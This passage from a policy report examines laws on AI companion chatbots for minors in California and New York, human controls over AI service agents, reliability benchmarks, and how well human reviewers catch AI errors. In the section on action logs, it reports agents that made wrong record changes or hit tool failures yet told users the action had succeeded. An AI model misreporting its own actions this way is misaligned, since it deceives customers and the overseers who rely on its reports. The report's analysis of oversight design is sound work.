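- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- adverse discrimination that violates state or federal law

The amended text therefore still covers discrimination. This might include a companion that gave worse help to children who write in a particular dialect, but only if the difference was unlawful, and many quality-of-service harms are lawful.

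For each harm, the company must summarize the results of "any evaluation" and describe the methods used. It must cite the public benchmarks it consulted, describe any other tests, and name the experts who helped design new ones. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. The law sets no minimum number or length of test conversations and no maximum failure rate. A company could satisfy much of the law's wording with a superficial assessment, although it must also take and document reasonable steps against every risk it finds.

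The law is more specific about the companion's behavior. The company must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 behaviors with children, including discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on the companion for emotional support, using excessive flattery, expressing romantic interest and claiming to be human or capable of emotion. Testers can count most of these behaviors in simulated conversations. The company must also limit a child's use to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting, and have a protocol for crises.

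### The audit and the missing perjury clause

An independent auditor must examine existing companions by January 1, 2029, and again every two years. A companion launched after that date needs its first audit before release. An update also needs an audit before release if the risk assessment shows that it increases the danger to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

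The auditor reports on whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes the testing behind its safety measures. This is mainly an audit of internal controls, so an auditor could examine Milo's test records without talking to Milo.

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section. One requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the official summary at the top of the act still describes that version. But it applies only if a related bill, AB 1405, did not become law by January 1, 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 9 as Chapter 178, so the version without the perjury clause should apply. That version requires auditors to sign a statement that they followed AB 1405, and they can lose their place on a state register if they break AB 1405's rules.

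That register need not open until January 1, 2029, the day the first audits are due. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from checking their own work or seeking a job with the company during an audit. An audit finished in 2028 might therefore be subject to little more than SB 1119's general requirement that the auditor be independent.

The company keeps the full report and, within 30 business days, sends the attorney general a summary with an executive's confirmation that it is accurate. Within 90 days it posts a "high-level summary" online. The attorney general can demand the full report only for cause, and the company can redact trade secrets from it. The report remains confidential, although the state may use it to enforce the law. Under the July version, companies would have had to send every report to the attorney general, and researchers would have had access to anonymized audit data.

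### Bans instead of tests

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for users under 18 but requires no assessment or audit. Its list of prohibited features, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), includes those that suggest the chatbot is human, imply a personal or professional relationship, flatter the user, encourage secrecy or ask unprompted questions about feelings. The attorney general can prohibit other features by regulation.

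| | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 1, 2027 for assessments; first audits due by 2029 | January 1, 2027 |
| Products | Companions able to meet a user's social needs | Almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except narrow customer service and work tools |
| Flattery of minors | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Prohibited |
| Memory | Off by default, with looser rules from age 16 | No personal or health details from earlier sessions or from more than 12 hours ago |
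| Testing before release | Documented risk assessment | None |
| Outside audit | Every two years for large companies | None |
| Highest civil penalty | $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |

New York's law also covers many advisers. A homework helper that presents itself as a pupil's teacher could break the ban on implying a professional relationship or a position of authority. Robin, the refund agent, is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything except customer service.

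A ban is simpler to state than a testing duty, but the company still needs tests to know whether it complies. In the *FIGS* comparison, even the least sycophantic assistant failed more than a third of the scenarios. Those scenarios were designed to provoke flattery and did not focus on children, but a rule with no threshold leaves little room for failure. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would in effect keep minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

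Connecticut's companion law makes foreseeability the standard for protecting minors. A California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025 also used foreseeability, and would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that was foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. A foreseeability rule prescribes no tests, and a company might even prefer not to run any, since a bad result would prove that it knew of the risk. But not having tested is a weak defense where published research already describes the harm, because foreseeability normally depends on what a reasonable company would have expected.

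Colorado's 2024 act would have required deployers of high-risk automated decision systems to complete an impact assessment every year, but SB 26-189 dropped that duty. An AI adviser for adults in Colorado will therefore usually not have to be tested or audited.

### Objections to mandatory assessments

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against SB 1119, whose rules it considered prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network complained of disproportionate costs for start-ups. The final text partly addresses these objections by exempting smaller companies from audits until 2032 and letting one assessment cover similar chatbots. The exemption may be too generous. Many specialized companion companies probably earn far less than $500 million, so the apps most focused on emotional relationships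 could go without an audit the longest. These companies must still do the risk assessment, and simulated conversations are cheap enough for a small company to run hundreds.

The lack of a settled standard for auditors is a harder problem. AB 1405 requires them to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that none exist. California has chosen to build the auditing profession before its standards are settled. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets out how outside organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. If the state waited for auditors to agree on standards, they would lose their main reason to do so. But until they agree on methods, two companies with equally clean reports may have met very different standards.

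The legislature justified keeping the reports secret by saying this would protect proprietary information, and companies may be more candid with auditors if outsiders cannot read the results. These are good reasons to withhold system prompts and security flaws, but not to withhold how often a companion tried to keep a child from ending a conversation, which any customer with enough patience could measure.

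Both laws also affect adults, who must let the company establish their age or accept a child's version, which in California includes the two-hour daily limit. Supporters reply that the law relies first on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or the app store, so most adults should not have to send identity documents to a chatbot company. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the data afterwards. These rules reduce the loss of privacy, but companies can still misjudge a user's age.

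### New York City's experience with hiring audits

The best evidence on mandatory AI audits comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as in Robin's refund audit. This law does not prohibit employers from using a tool with a low ratio.

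For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from only 18. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report broke the law, because the law covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who described trouble getting data and disagreement over who counted as a legitimate auditor. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible cases at the same companies. None of this research measured whether the audits made hiring fairer.

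SB 1119 avoids some of these faults. Its coverage depends less on a company's account of how much it relies on the software, and the attorney general will be able to see which large companies have failed to send a summary. But it also sets no minimum audit result, and it requires companies to publish less. Employers in New York City have to publish their selection rates and ratios, while a companion company in California can describe its audit without giving any failure rates.

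## Human control of service agents that can act

A service agent with tools can lose a payment or cancel a flight by mistake within seconds, before anyone rereads the conversation. Companies limit the damage with seven kinds of control, which the table lists from strongest to weakest. The strongest controls work even if nobody notices the mistake.

| Control | What triggers it | Who acts | Main cost |
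|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An attempt to use a tool or record outside the agent's job | Software blocks the attempt | Staff must do whatever the agent cannot |
| Spending limits | A payment or running total above a cap | Software blocks the payment and alerts staff | Delays for customers with large, valid claims |
| Approval before an action | An action on a set list, such as a refund above $100 | A staff member approves or rejects it | Staff time, and a wait for the customer |
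| Routing of hard cases | Signs that a request is complicated | A person, or a slower AI process | Extra time, missed cases and needless referrals |
| Live monitoring | An unusual pattern, such as a jump in refunds | A supervisor, who can pause the agent | Staff on call, and false alarms |
| Sampling afterwards | A schedule or a random draw | A reviewer | Staff time, after the harm has happened |
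| Rollback | A mistake that someone has found | Staff or software reverse the action | Some losses are permanent |

### Permissions and spending limits

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use and whose records it can open. The software that runs the tools has to enforce these permissions. If Robin's $200 refund limit existed only in its system prompt, a persuasive customer or a misreading by the model could lead Robin to exceed it. Payment software that rejects every larger refund from Robin's account prevents this.

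Permissions should also limit whom an action affects. Shi and DiFranzo point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that access to a customer's account does not give an agent authority over every traveler on a booking. According to *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), limits like these become the main point of control for AI agents, because an agent chooses its steps as it works and designers cannot specify them all in advance.

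A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total paid out. If Robin wrongly paid 300 customers $190 each, Alder & Finch would lose $57,000 even though every refund was under the $200 cap. The retailer therefore also needs caps on the daily total and on payments to any one customer. In the week after Christmas, valid refunds might reach the daily cap by noon, so someone has to be available to raise it.

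### Fifty hours of approvals a day

With an approval rule, the agent prepares an action and the software holds it until a staff member decides. Suppose Alder & Finch handles 10,000 refunds a day and requires approval for 10% of them, at three minutes each. Reviewing those 1,000 refunds would take 50 staff hours a day, or a little over six hours each for eight people. Reviewing every refund would take about 80 people.

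If an hour of staff time costs $30, each approval costs $1.50. The average saving from a review is the chance that the refund is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the loss if nobody does. If 5% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, the saving is 4% of the loss, so reviews pay for themselves only when a mistake would cost more than $37.50. If reviewers caught only 20%, that figure would rise to $150. Real catch rates vary a lot, so the company should measure its own before setting a threshold.

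The loss in this calculation is the amount that nobody can recover, which may differ from the transaction amount. Staff can cancel a $400 store credit the next morning if the customer hasn't spent it. But a customer may permanently lose a $90 airline seat if the agent cancels it and the airline sells it to someone else. The threshold for approval should therefore be lower for actions that are hard to undo. A company can also make more actions reversible by holding payments overnight, though this delays every customer by a day.

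Shi and DiFranzo add that an approval request must come before the action takes effect and show exactly what the action will do. Frequent, vague requests encourage people to click "yes" out of habit.

An approval threshold based only on the company's own losses misses wrong refusals such as Denise's, just as the $200 limit does. To protect customers too, the company would have to include customers' losses when setting the threshold and review some large refusals.

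### Measuring reliability over repeated attempts

How much supervision an agent needs depends on how often it fails and whether its failures are predictable. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this. A language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a written policy and a set of tools. At the end, software compares the company's database with the correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. An agent that sends a refund to the wrong card fails, however polite it was. But an agent can still pass if it processes a return without getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

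Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged across tasks. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. More often than not, at least one of eight customers with the same problem would get the wrong result.

To estimate pass^k, testers run a task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For example, if an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, both runs succeeded in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 28 / 45, or about 62%.

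Two agents with the same average success rate can need very different supervision. For example, an erratic agent might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while a predictable one always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the other. Their pass^8, the average chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, is 43% for the erratic agent and 90% for the predictable one. Staff can take over the one task that the predictable agent always fails, but they don't know which of the erratic agent's conversations to watch.

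In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Its pass^8 on retail, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. It would have been about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a score of 79.5% on a cleaned-up set of the airline tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, put the ceiling for text agents at about 85% on a single attempt, and reported that the best voice agents' scores rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Its banking tasks are harder because they depend on a large collection of internal documents. Claude Opus 4.7 still had about 63 percentage points to gain on them when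 Sierra tested it. Scores from different years are only roughly comparable because Sierra has corrected errors in the older tasks.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave models 507 business tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking support and office support, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt failed if the agent left out a required change or made a wrong or extra one.

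| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 is much closer to the predictable agent than Kimi-K3 is. It leads by nine points on single attempts but by 30 points when an agent must succeed on all 20, so a company that compared only single attempts would miss most of the difference. Newer models are not always better, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts and the older GPT-5.4 on 65.4%. Results also vary by type of work, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 81% in retail and 50% in travel bookings.

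*E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work inside software products, found that Kimi-K3 succeeded on 73.8% of single attempts but completed only 58.8% of tasks on all three attempts.

### When customers argue, ask why or give up

Tests of service agents usually use cooperative customers, though real customers argue or leave. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 132 customer-service cases, each with a policy and a correct outcome. They ran every case with eight types of simulated customer, and three times with a neutral one. In 71 cases, the agent had to follow rules to approve or refuse a request, and in 68 of these the policy let it offer to involve a manager after refusing. In another 34, it had to pass the case to a manager.

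In a pilot with one model, the customer's behavior changed the outcome only when the policy let the case go to a manager, so the researchers mostly kept cases with that option. Their scores therefore describe situations in which customers can influence the result, and agents might look steadier in ordinary customer service.

Customer pushback had little effect in the full study. Among the 14 models with complete transcripts, customers who became frustrated at a refusal lowered the completion rate by an average of half a percentage point. Agents made the wrong decision about as often with every type of customer, and the difference in completion rate arose at the end of the conversation.

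Some simulated customers gave up as soon as they heard a refusal. In the 34 cases that required a manager, they left before the agent had taken a callback number and notified the manager. Completion fell from 71.6% with neutral customers to 47.7% with these customers. A company could avoid much of this drop by having its software open the referral automatically, using the contact details already on file.

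Other customers got what they wanted and then asked why the problem had happened. In approved cases where the policy included a route to a manager, 31.2% of these conversations ended in a needless hand-off, compared with 3.8% for neutral customers. In one case, the agent restored a service that someone had removed by mistake. The record gave no further reason, but 17 of 20 models sent the customer to a manager instead of saying so and closing the case. At these rates, 1,000 such customers would produce 274 extra hand-offs, or almost 14 hours of staff time at three minutes each.

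The agents' decisions were much better than their overall scores suggest. GPT-6 Astra reached the correct decision 97.2% of the time but completed every required step in only 82.7% of conversations. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed every step in 94.1%. A retailer that checked only whether Robin's refund decisions were correct would not notice that a customer was still waiting for a manager to call.

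### Routing the hard cases

Routing gives extra care only to complex requests. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026), a language model labels the conversation "simple" or "complex" after each customer message. A retail request counts as complex if, for example, it involves several orders, a damaged item or a fallback such as "exchange it if you have one in blue, otherwise refund me." Once a conversation is labeled complex, it keeps that label.

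From then on, the agent's instructions encourage it to clear up conflicts with the customer. Before changing any company record, the same model also rechecks whether this is the right order, whether the details match the request and whether the change would block a later step. No person takes part, although a company could use the same labels to send cases to staff.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 114 retail tasks from a later version of τ-bench. They had a model use conversations without routing to pick out 61 tasks in which requests, rules or records conflicted. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least three of four runs.

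| Customer model / agent model | 61 conflicted tasks: solved without and with routing | All 114 tasks: solved without and with routing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 37, then 45 | 67, then 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 / ChatGPT 5.5 | 48, then 53 | 96, then 89 |
| Gemini 3.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 41, then 45 | 89, then 93 |

Routing helped with the conflicted tasks in every setup, but it worryingly left ChatGPT 5.5 worse off overall, with five more conflicted tasks solved and 12 fewer of the other 53. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine requests can dilute the benefit, but dilution would not explain an overall loss. The drop might be partly due to chance, so a company would need to test routing on routine requests as well before switching it on.

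The router also missed many of the conflicted tasks. In the setup that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, it labeled only 21 of the 61 as complex in any of the four runs. Most of the conversations it caught looked routine at first and became complicated later, for instance when the agent found that an item was out of stock, so a single check of the opening message would have missed them.

The extra care takes time. In eight tasks that failed without routing but succeeded with it, the average conversation grew from 36 to 74 seconds, and the agent made about twice as many tool calls. Customers had to write less than one extra message on average.

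This check can also miss wrong refusals, because it runs only before the agent changes a record and a refusal may change nothing. Alder & Finch could fix this by making Robin submit each refusal through a tool, so the software can hold and check it like a payment.

### Live monitoring and sampling

Monitoring software can raise an alarm when the agent's overall behavior changes. Suppose Robin normally approves 80% of refund requests and decides 400 an hour. Hourly approvals would vary by chance, usually between 296 and 344. An alarm set to go off outside that range would do so by mistake about once every two weeks. It would quickly catch a faulty policy update that cut approvals to 60%, but would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one customer in 200.

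Reading a sample can reveal smaller faults. If 3% of refusals are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal, and reading it takes five hours at three minutes per refusal. If only one refusal in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 10%, so reviewers should also read cases with warning signs. Robin's reviewers could look for refusals where the customer described something that had stopped working, or left immediately afterwards.

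A reviewer who finds a wrong refusal in a sample needs the authority to pay the customer and to report the fault to whoever maintains the document search. If the fault is serious, the supervisor also needs a way to pause refunds while Robin continues to answer questions.

### A log that the agent does not write

Supervisors need to know what an agent did, but its own messages are poor evidence of that. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes changed the wrong record, or gave a record the wrong status, and still reported success. Wrong updates made up 10% of failures for the average model, but 2% for Claude Opus 5. Much more often, agents failed to recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes they carried on as if the action had worked.

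The software that runs an AI service agent's tools should write the action log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. If the payment service fails during a refund and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, a log based on the agent's messages would contain a refund that never happened, even though the payment service's own record would contain the error. Another program can compare the action log with the agent's messages and alert staff when they disagree.

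Shi and DiFranzo recommend that the record link the customer's request to the agent's permissions, the policy it applied, each tool call, the data involved, the time, and any check or escalation. Robin's log also needs to include the search terms Robin used and the pages it found.

The log also needs to show the order of events. In PersonaChatBench, the models Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes announced a decision before looking up the required information. The final message could be the same in either order, so reviewers could detect the problem only from the times in the log. If the log also stores the model's explanation of its decision, it should label this as the agent's account, since the model generates it in the same way as its other messages.

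A checker that uses the same model as the agent, like Chen and colleagues' second check, may repeat the agent's mistakes. A check against the payment database is more independent. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose customers' and workers' private data without making errors any easier to correct, so companies should restrict who can read the logs and how long they keep them.

### Undoing what the agent did

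Rollback means reversing an action, such as canceling a refund before the bank processes it. Retrying the action is different, and can make things worse if the customer then receives two payments. Some actions cannot be reversed. If an agent cancels a traveler's cheap ticket, the company can compensate the traveler but may be unable to get the ticket back. Before releasing an agent, the company should decide for each tool who can undo an action, how, and by when.

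Public documents rarely explain this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other sources about AI agents, and counted how many clearly described each kind of control:

| Feature | Sources that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 of 63 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
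| Recovery or rollback | 2 |
| A way for people to contest an action | 1 |

Only one source clearly described a way to contest an action, and it was about AI design in general rather than a working agent. Another 38 sources mentioned recovery without giving enough detail. These numbers do not show how many agents in use lack rollback, because companies may have controls that they don't publish, and researchers have little reason to describe a complaints desk in a paper. One researcher also did most of the classification, and nobody else coded the sources independently as a check. Still, a retailer choosing an agent from public documents would learn far more about what the agent can do than about how to reverse its actions.

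One fault can affect thousands of customers, so a company must also be able to reverse an agent's actions in bulk. For wrong refusals like Denise's, staff could reopen every similar case in the log without waiting for customers to complain. Recovering wrong payments is harder, because many customers will have spent the money in good faith and chasing a $20 refund may cost more than $20.

### What Article 14 requires

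The EU's AI Act turns some of these controls into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, which will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
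- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider builds them into the system or specifies what the deployer must set up. Other articles require the system to record events automatically, and require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

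Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision, although two people must confirm matches from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. It also does not specify how many staff must oversee a system or the minimum share of errors they must catch. A bank could therefore let an agent decide most loan applications if trained staff could follow its work, overrule it and stop it. But two people overseeing 10,000 decisions a day could together read only about 250 of them at three minutes each.

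## How well human reviewers catch errors

Approval queues, weekly samples and appeals all rely on a person noticing when an AI system is wrong. In experiments, people often miss these errors, even when they are experts and know the system makes mistakes. How many they catch depends heavily on what they can see and how easily they can check it.

Automation bias, or deferring too much to a machine, takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A staff member with this bias would uphold Robin's refusal of Denise's refund because Robin usually gets the policy right. The opposite mistake is unwarranted rejection, in which a person overrides a machine that was right. For example, a staff member who distrusts Robin might pay a claim that Robin was right to refuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause unwarranted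 rejection.

### How many errors remain after review

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *r* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and put right, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they spoil. The share still wrong after review is:

*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose Robin gets 5% of 10,000 refund decisions wrong and staff review them all. They correct 60% of the 500 errors, leaving 200, but also wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 95. The total is now 295 wrong decisions (2.95%), so review reduces errors by only 41% even though staff catch 60% of them.

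Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If the two work independently and either can change a decision, they catch 84% of the errors but make almost 2% of the correct decisions wrong, leaving 269 wrong decisions in total. These new errors matter more as the system improves. With only the original reviewer, checking every decision would do more harm than good once Robin's error rate fell below about 1.6%.

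Real reviewers can be much worse than this. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If Alder & Finch's staff disagreed at those rates and acted on every disagreement, 1,230 of the 10,000 decisions would be wrong after review, more than twice as many as without review.

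### Experiments on reviewers

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors, and participants could see the original table on the screen. People caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for which figures counted. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules well, and only 21% of people accepted it.

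Denise's refusal resembles the errors that people caught 31% of the time. Robin has the right order date and applies the 30-day rule correctly, so a reviewer would object only if they knew about the separate rule for faulty goods.

Professionals trained to evaluate AI output can still miss its errors. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. About 70% chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors offered advice with serious planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free advice.

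No group in that trial worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

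Wrong refusals may be especially likely to survive review. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the answers marked correct. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told some teachers that the suggestion came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who were told it came from an AI gave grades 22% further from the fair one. When it was too generous, the stated source made no significant difference.

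Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended up, on average, 1.4 points out of ten away from the fair one. Those who thought an AI had given it ended up only about 0.3 points further away, so part of the problem may be deference to any earlier decision.

More time does not necessarily help people who lack the knowledge to judge an answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly. After about 20 minutes of online research to check each answer, the participants got 73% to 74% right, about as well as they would have done by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong, often because they had found no evidence against the answers.

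### When people reject good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar pattern in fact-checking. In that study, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false and were shown GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. They got 73.5% right, almost exactly what GPT-4o would have scored alone. They would have done better by following GPT-4o when it was confident, but they got 62% right when it gave even odds.

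These results are consistent with the evidence of automation bias. The same reviewer can accept bad advice on one case and reject good advice on the next, which makes both parts of the formula worse. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its rating was most uncertain. This saves effort when the AI is right but makes its confident errors harder to catch.

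### What changes the catch rate

How well reviewers catch errors probably depends most on how easily they can check the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research covering five studies and 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Showing a link to the policy page Robin used next to Denise's original message makes checking easier, but a well-written paragraph on why the refusal was fair may only make the refusal more convincing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that language models' fluent explanations make their answers seem more credible.

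Reviewers also need the original evidence, because the output may show no sign of a mistake. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer's filing cited cases that did not exist. The trial court missed this and relied on the cases in its order, which an appeal court later threw out. Looking up the cases would have exposed the problem. Omissions are harder to spot, since every sentence in an incomplete summary can be true. *Flow-by-Flow* reports a 3.45% omission rate and a 1.47% rate of invented content in AI-written clinical summaries.

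Such low error rates are also a problem because reviewers get used to seeing correct work. Most experiments cannot measure this effect well because they contain too many errors. In Beck and colleagues' study, four of the seven figures that counted towards people's scores were wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan faced errors in three cases out of six. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of Robin's decisions would see about one error an hour at a 5% error rate, but only one every ten hours at 0.5%. Catch rates in real work could therefore be lower than in these experiments. Beck and colleagues did find that people who started with three correct figures were no less alert than those who started with three wrong ones, but this does not show how alert they would be after a week of correct figures.

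The evidence on time and workload is mixed. People who spent longer on Beck and colleagues' task caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not set these times, so the slower participants may simply have been more cautious. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review that found a heavy mental load worsens automation bias.

The effort required to reject an AI's answer also affects how well reviewers catch errors. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants caught fewer errors than the others but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. If Alder & Finch's staff can uphold a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, the retailer should expect them to overturn fewer refusals, including fewer of those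 they ought to overturn.

### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's decision. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions, measures like this that interrupt automatic acceptance have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three such measures failed in a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found such measures made automation bias worse. Deciding first also loses most of the time that AI saves, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. The extra time is easier to accept for appeals, which are rarer than first decisions. A staff member could read Denise's message and the returns policy, decide, and only then open Robin's answer.

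Warnings about particular cases can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT's advice, which contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, marked red, yellow or green and based on the judgment of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot show which part of the warning worked. Models may also be better at spotting planted errors than errors they would have made themselves, in which case a green rating could give false reassurance.

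A company can also use planted errors to measure its own reviewers. Alder & Finch could slip 100 wrong decisions into the review queue over a few months and make sure that none reached a customer. If staff caught 60, the true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who spot most wrong digits may still miss most misapplied rules. The retailer would also need to include decisions it knows to be correct, to measure how many the staff wrongly change. The experiments described here did not test whether planting errors also keeps reviewers alert.

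Bonuses are less promising. Beck and colleagues offered an extra £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants, but it made no meaningful difference, though the sum may have been too small. The choice of reviewer mattered more, as people skeptical of AI were more accurate than its admirers, even though they also rejected more correct figures.

A company can also have people review only the cases where the AI is unsure. In the second stage of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the rest to people. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help and about 73.3% for the AI alone. This approach depends on confidence scores that match how often the AI is right, which the researchers had checked against known answers. It would also have missed the error in Denise's case. Robin's search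 never found the page on faulty goods, so nothing would have lowered its confidence score. A retailer that sends only doubtful cases to staff should also have them read a random sample of the confident ones.

The benefit of review may shrink as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, people would add almost nothing on this fact-checking task. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 professionals one of 13 models or no AI. More powerful models produced better work on their own, but the quality of the work people did with them stayed about the same.

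### Does weak review only shift the blame?

Green (2021) wrote the classic critique of human oversight, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies, and argued that most of the evidence contradicts their basic assumption that people can reliably do the checking required of them. Requiring a human reviewer then makes matters worse by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe, and by moving the blame from the leaders who chose the system to frontline staff who have little power over it.

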